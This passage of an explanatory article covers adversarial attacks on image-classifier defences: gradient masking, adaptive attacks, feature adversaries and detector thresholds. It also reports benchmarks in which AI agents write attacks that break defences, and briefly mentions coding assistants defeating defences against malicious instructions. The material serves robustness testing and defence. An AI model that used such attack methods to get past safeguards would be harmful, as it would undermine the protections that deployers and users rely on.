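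Cryptography can also help the attacker. In one construction, every ordinary input contains a bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A classifier can therefore read the label from the unencrypted copy. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another random bit next to it. Without the secret key, no efficient defender can tell whether the two bits differ or do better than guessing the label. No efficient transformation can help, because one that did would break the encryption.

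Gluch and colleagues measure computing power by circuit size. They prove that for every classification task that a circuit of roughly size √S can learn, there is either an attack of about size S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, or a defence of about size S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S. If S is 10¹², the losing side is limited to circuits smaller than about a million. The attacker may submit any inputs, as long as the defender doesn't flag them noticeably more or less often than ordinary ones.

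The theorem doesn't determine which side wins for a given task, such as malware detection, and it is unknown whether the theorem still holds with a smaller advantage. An earlier version of the work, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proves that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification when both sides have limited computing power. But its framework measures detection by how often the defender flags inputs overall, not by whether the defender catches every small change to a given input, so it doesn't settle the question that Tramèr left open.

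## Testing a transformation against attacks designed for it

Most transformations have no certificate of robustness, so the main evidence for them is that attacks on them fail. But an attack may fail only because its search was poor.

Testing against an adaptive attack helps only if the attack is a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. From three leading machine-learning conferences, they chose thirteen recent defences described as robust to white-box attackers. Using only known techniques, they found that every defence gave much weaker protection than claimed. Twelve of the thirteen research teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

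The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for some of the thirteen defences. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8/255, or up to 0.01 for ensemble diversity.

| Defence | Method | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
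| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Mixes the input with random pictures | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | As above | 50% | 32% |

Only Mixup inference and ME-Net transform the input, but the other defences failed in ways that a transformation can too.

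### The evaluation, step by step

The tester first states what the attacker knows and how much they can change an input. The changes must be too small to alter the correct label. One of the thirteen defences reportedly classified over 75% of MNIST digits correctly when the attacker could change 55 pixels, but changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. No classifier should score that high when the attacker can change 55 pixels, so the attack used in the test was probably too weak.

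Next, the tester attacks the whole pipeline, g(T(x)), until more steps no longer reduce accuracy. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity stopped after ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size in the same kind of attack, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250. Three attempts per picture, each from a different random starting point, reduced it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and moves back towards the original, and after a few repetitions accuracy was 0%.

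If T has no useful gradient, the tester substitutes an approximate one (BPDA), and if T is random, the tester averages the gradient over many draws (EOT). Testing ME-Net requires both methods, but its original evaluation used only BPDA. Adding EOT, with 40 draws at each attack step, reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net fell to 32%, although the same network keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was probably too weak.

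Mixup Inference tested its defence by running several complete attacks on each picture and averaging the resulting changes. If each attack fails because its gradients are unreliable, averaging their results is unlikely to do much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step of the attack.

Attacking each component alone helps show where the robustness comes from. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without the deletion and reconstruction, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. An ordinary network would have fallen to about zero, so much of the remaining 15% seems to come from training on damaged pictures, not from transforming the input at test time. Another of the thirteen defences scored each class by adding four terms. Only one term mattered, and attacking it alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

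The tester should also try attacks that need no gradients. If they do better than a gradient attack, the gradients are misleading. With the k-Winners-Take-All defence, the network's output jumps after tiny changes to the input, so a gradient is valid only very close to where the attacker computes it. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random changes to the picture and reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The designers had relied on attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the network. Such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

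Raising the budget checks whether the attack works, because accuracy must eventually reach zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by 0.5, they can turn every picture the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% right. The paper on the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% at this budget, and cited the falling accuracy as evidence that the defence was not masking gradients. But a series of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation had made the gradients numerically unstable.

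Breaking one implementation doesn't prove that the idea behind it is worthless. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, found that error-correcting output codes make ensembles of networks more robust than ordinary ensembles. They improved the codes further with a form of adversarial training.

Finally, the tester compares the pipeline with a model without the transformation that has the same architecture and training and similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. Mixup inference reached 43.9%, but its designers had applied it to an adversarially trained network that reaches 42.5% by itself.

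### The robust sparse Fourier transform

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposed the defence with the implausible result on MNIST. The defence is meant for an attacker who changes only a few pixels but can change each by any amount, similar to putting a sticker on a road sign. It uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, to describe a picture as a mixture of wave patterns, and keeps only the k strongest.

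Simple compression wouldn't be enough, because one extremely bright pixel affects all the patterns, including the ones the defence keeps. The defence therefore estimates the original picture and the attacker's changes together. If y is the picture it receives and the attacker has changed at most t pixels, it works as follows:

1. Start with a blank estimate of the picture and a blank estimate of the changes.
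2. Subtract the estimated changes from y, compute the strength of each wave pattern, and keep the k strongest as the new estimate of the picture.
3. Subtract the previous estimate of the picture from y, and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then convert the k patterns back into a picture and classify it.

The defender trains the classifier on pictures compressed to k patterns. This lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

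Bafna and colleagues prove that the recovered picture is close to the compressed original, whichever t pixels the attacker changes. For a picture with n pixels, the distance between them is at most on the order of

√(kt/n) · ‖r‖,

where r is the part of the original picture that compression discards. But this guarantees the right label only if the decision boundary is further away than that, and the theorem doesn't involve the classifier at all.

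Bafna and colleagues tested their defence against attacks that targeted the network without it. With 30 altered pixels, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 24.8% without the defence and recovered to 83.1% with it. When the attacker could choose how many pixels to change, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 0% and recovered to 85.7%. They acknowledged that an attacker might design a picture that still fooled the network after the defence had processed it, but they thought this would be difficult because the defence had no gradient. They also suggested random starting estimates as an extra precaution, but didn't use them in the experiments.

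The defence does have a gradient, because the cosine transform is linear and keeping the k strongest patterns leaves their strengths unchanged. A small change to the input therefore passes through linearly unless it alters which k patterns are strongest. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the defence in software that computes gradients automatically, placed it in front of the classifier and ran an existing attack on the whole pipeline. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels. In an earlier study, the same attack needed about 15 against an undefended network, so the defence gave no measurable protection.

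### Feature adversaries

If a pipeline rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker has to fool the classifier without making the input look unusual, and combining the two aims in one search can be difficult. A feature adversary avoids this problem by imitating the internal features of an ordinary input from another class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the method, which Sabour and colleagues introduced, as

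minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x*)‖² while no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε.

Here x is the attacker's input, x′ the altered version, x* an ordinary input from another class, and h(x) the list of values that x produces at some layer inside the network. If h(x′) equals h(x*), everything the pipeline computes from those values is the same for both inputs, so the classifier gives x′ the label of x*, and a detector that uses only these values accepts x′ if it accepts x*. In practice the match is approximate, but it can be close enough to produce the same outcome.

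One of the thirteen defences was a detector that added random noise to a picture and measured how much the class scores changed. Attacks that minimise the change to a picture leave it close to the decision boundary, where noise often alters the label. Attacks that move a picture as far as possible into the wrong class produce unusually confident predictions. The detector could detect both kinds, and its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks.

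Tramèr and colleagues instead altered pictures so that their class scores matched those of an ordinary picture. The altered pictures always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of them. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise flagged 10%, because each check had to be more lenient to avoid extra false alarms. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none.

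A similar attack would be a good test of HashTran-DNN. The mimicry attack in its original evaluation imitated a harmless app's features, but an attacker who knows the trees could try to match that app's hashes instead. This might take fewer changes, since many apps reach the same leaf. The autoencoder would then receive a table much like those it learned to reconstruct.

Imitating another class is harder when the classifier's features are hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier researchers had difficulty matching another class's scores on adversarially trained networks, so this attack probably works less well against a detector that uses such a network.

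### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

False-negative rates can be compared only at the same false-positive rate, because a detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs.

In a hypothetical test, filters A and B each receive 10,000 harmless files and 200 disguised malicious ones. With the thresholds their designers chose, A misses 20 of the malicious files and B misses 60, but A flags ten times as many harmless files as B. The tester therefore raises A's threshold until both filters flag the same number of harmless files, then repeats the attack.

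| Filter | Harmless files flagged, of 10,000 | Malicious files missed, of 200 | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original threshold | 1,000 (10%) | 20 | 10% |
| B, original threshold | 100 (1%) | 60 | 30% |
| A, raised threshold | 100 (1%) | 110 | 55% |

B is the better filter for anyone who can accept false alarms on 1% of harmless files. Repeating the attack matters because files can get below a higher threshold more easily, so some that A caught before may now get through with a small further change.

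The tester should choose the threshold on unaltered harmless files that are not used in the final test. With a 1% limit on false positives and only 100 such files, the threshold would depend on a single file, so the sample has to be much larger.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that uses a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class, with the false-positive rate held at 5%. An input passes if the detector for its predicted class accepts it. The designers' attack had tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wastes the perturbation budget because the attacker needs to fool only one. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result, which reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The robust accuracy of a second version, which used the detectors as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%, lower than ordinary adversarial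 training achieves.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that new defences have continued to fail in much the same way. In one 2024 case, the people who attacked the defence also made a mistake.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based *Ensemble everything everywhere* partly on the human eye, which moves constantly and sees most of a scene out of focus. T makes four copies of a CIFAR picture, with resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4. It randomly shifts each copy, adds noise, alters the contrast and colour, and stacks the copies into one input. The network makes predictions at many layers. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so an attacker can't succeed just by fooling one layer very badly.

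They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the new class. Many robust networks share this property, so it seemed to be a sign of robustness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer to guarantee that an evading input existed near every picture, then checked whether the attack could find it. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claims made for the defence.

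They then trained the defence with its designers' public code and built a stronger attack in stages. The table starts with projected gradient descent, and each row after that, down to the additional steps, adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
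| Prepared with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Additional steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. The attacker prepared each picture on a version of the network that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then tested it on the original network. CrossMax had therefore been masking gradients. The test used only 100 pictures per dataset, so the final figures could be off by several points, but that error is small compared with the drop from 62% to 11%.

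An earlier version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is clearly visible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures above. They now save the altered pictures and use a separate program to evaluate them against the original defence and data, which makes such errors easier to catch.

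In a preliminary test with the correct limit, Fort measured over 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort attacked a stronger version of the network than the one that scored 14%, so the two results don't conflict. Both are far below the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. A lecture audience saw two altered pictures with a short list of possible labels and made the same mistakes as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If this is common, a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small picture appears to show. But two pictures are very little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes their attack made were recognisable.

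### Evaluation by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This is true of tools that run a fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack, for example, only partly broke two of the thirteen defences they studied, although they had broken both completely. But an AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents can attack defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers for image-classifier defences with public code, and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 from an online course, which use the same kinds of defence but have code written to be easy to analyse. Each agent received the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and was counted as breaking the defence if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

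The agents had to work in four stages, much as a human tester would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the 51 research implementations, got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11, a success rate of 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only six of the research implementations but 18 of the 24 course exercises. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the messy research code.

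No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agents never found a way round them. That was probably their most important limitation for testing transformations, which often mask gradients.

Agents improved quickly. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and that a group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures probably underestimate what agents can do now.

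Research on language models supports this. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read the code of three defences against malicious instructions and wrote attacks for them, raising the attack success rate by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining ideas from those methods. Tramèr and colleagues also used only known techniques, so a lack of original ideas may not limit agents much against image defences.

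*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that, for images, the strongest attacks have long been programs people write for a particular defence. Agents reduce the cost of writing them. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this comes to about $4 per research implementation it broke.

A defence that looks strong mainly because nobody has yet worked out how to attack it will therefore lose its advantage first. Agents help less directly when the obstacle is computation, as with BaRT's thousandfold increase, though they may find a more efficient attack. They can't reduce the smallest change that gets an input past the pipeline, so a defence that raises this minimum keeps that benefit.

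Defenders can run the same agents before they deploy a transformation. If an agent breaks it, they have found a weakness with little effort. If the agent fails, they still need to find out why, because it may have been unable to run the code.
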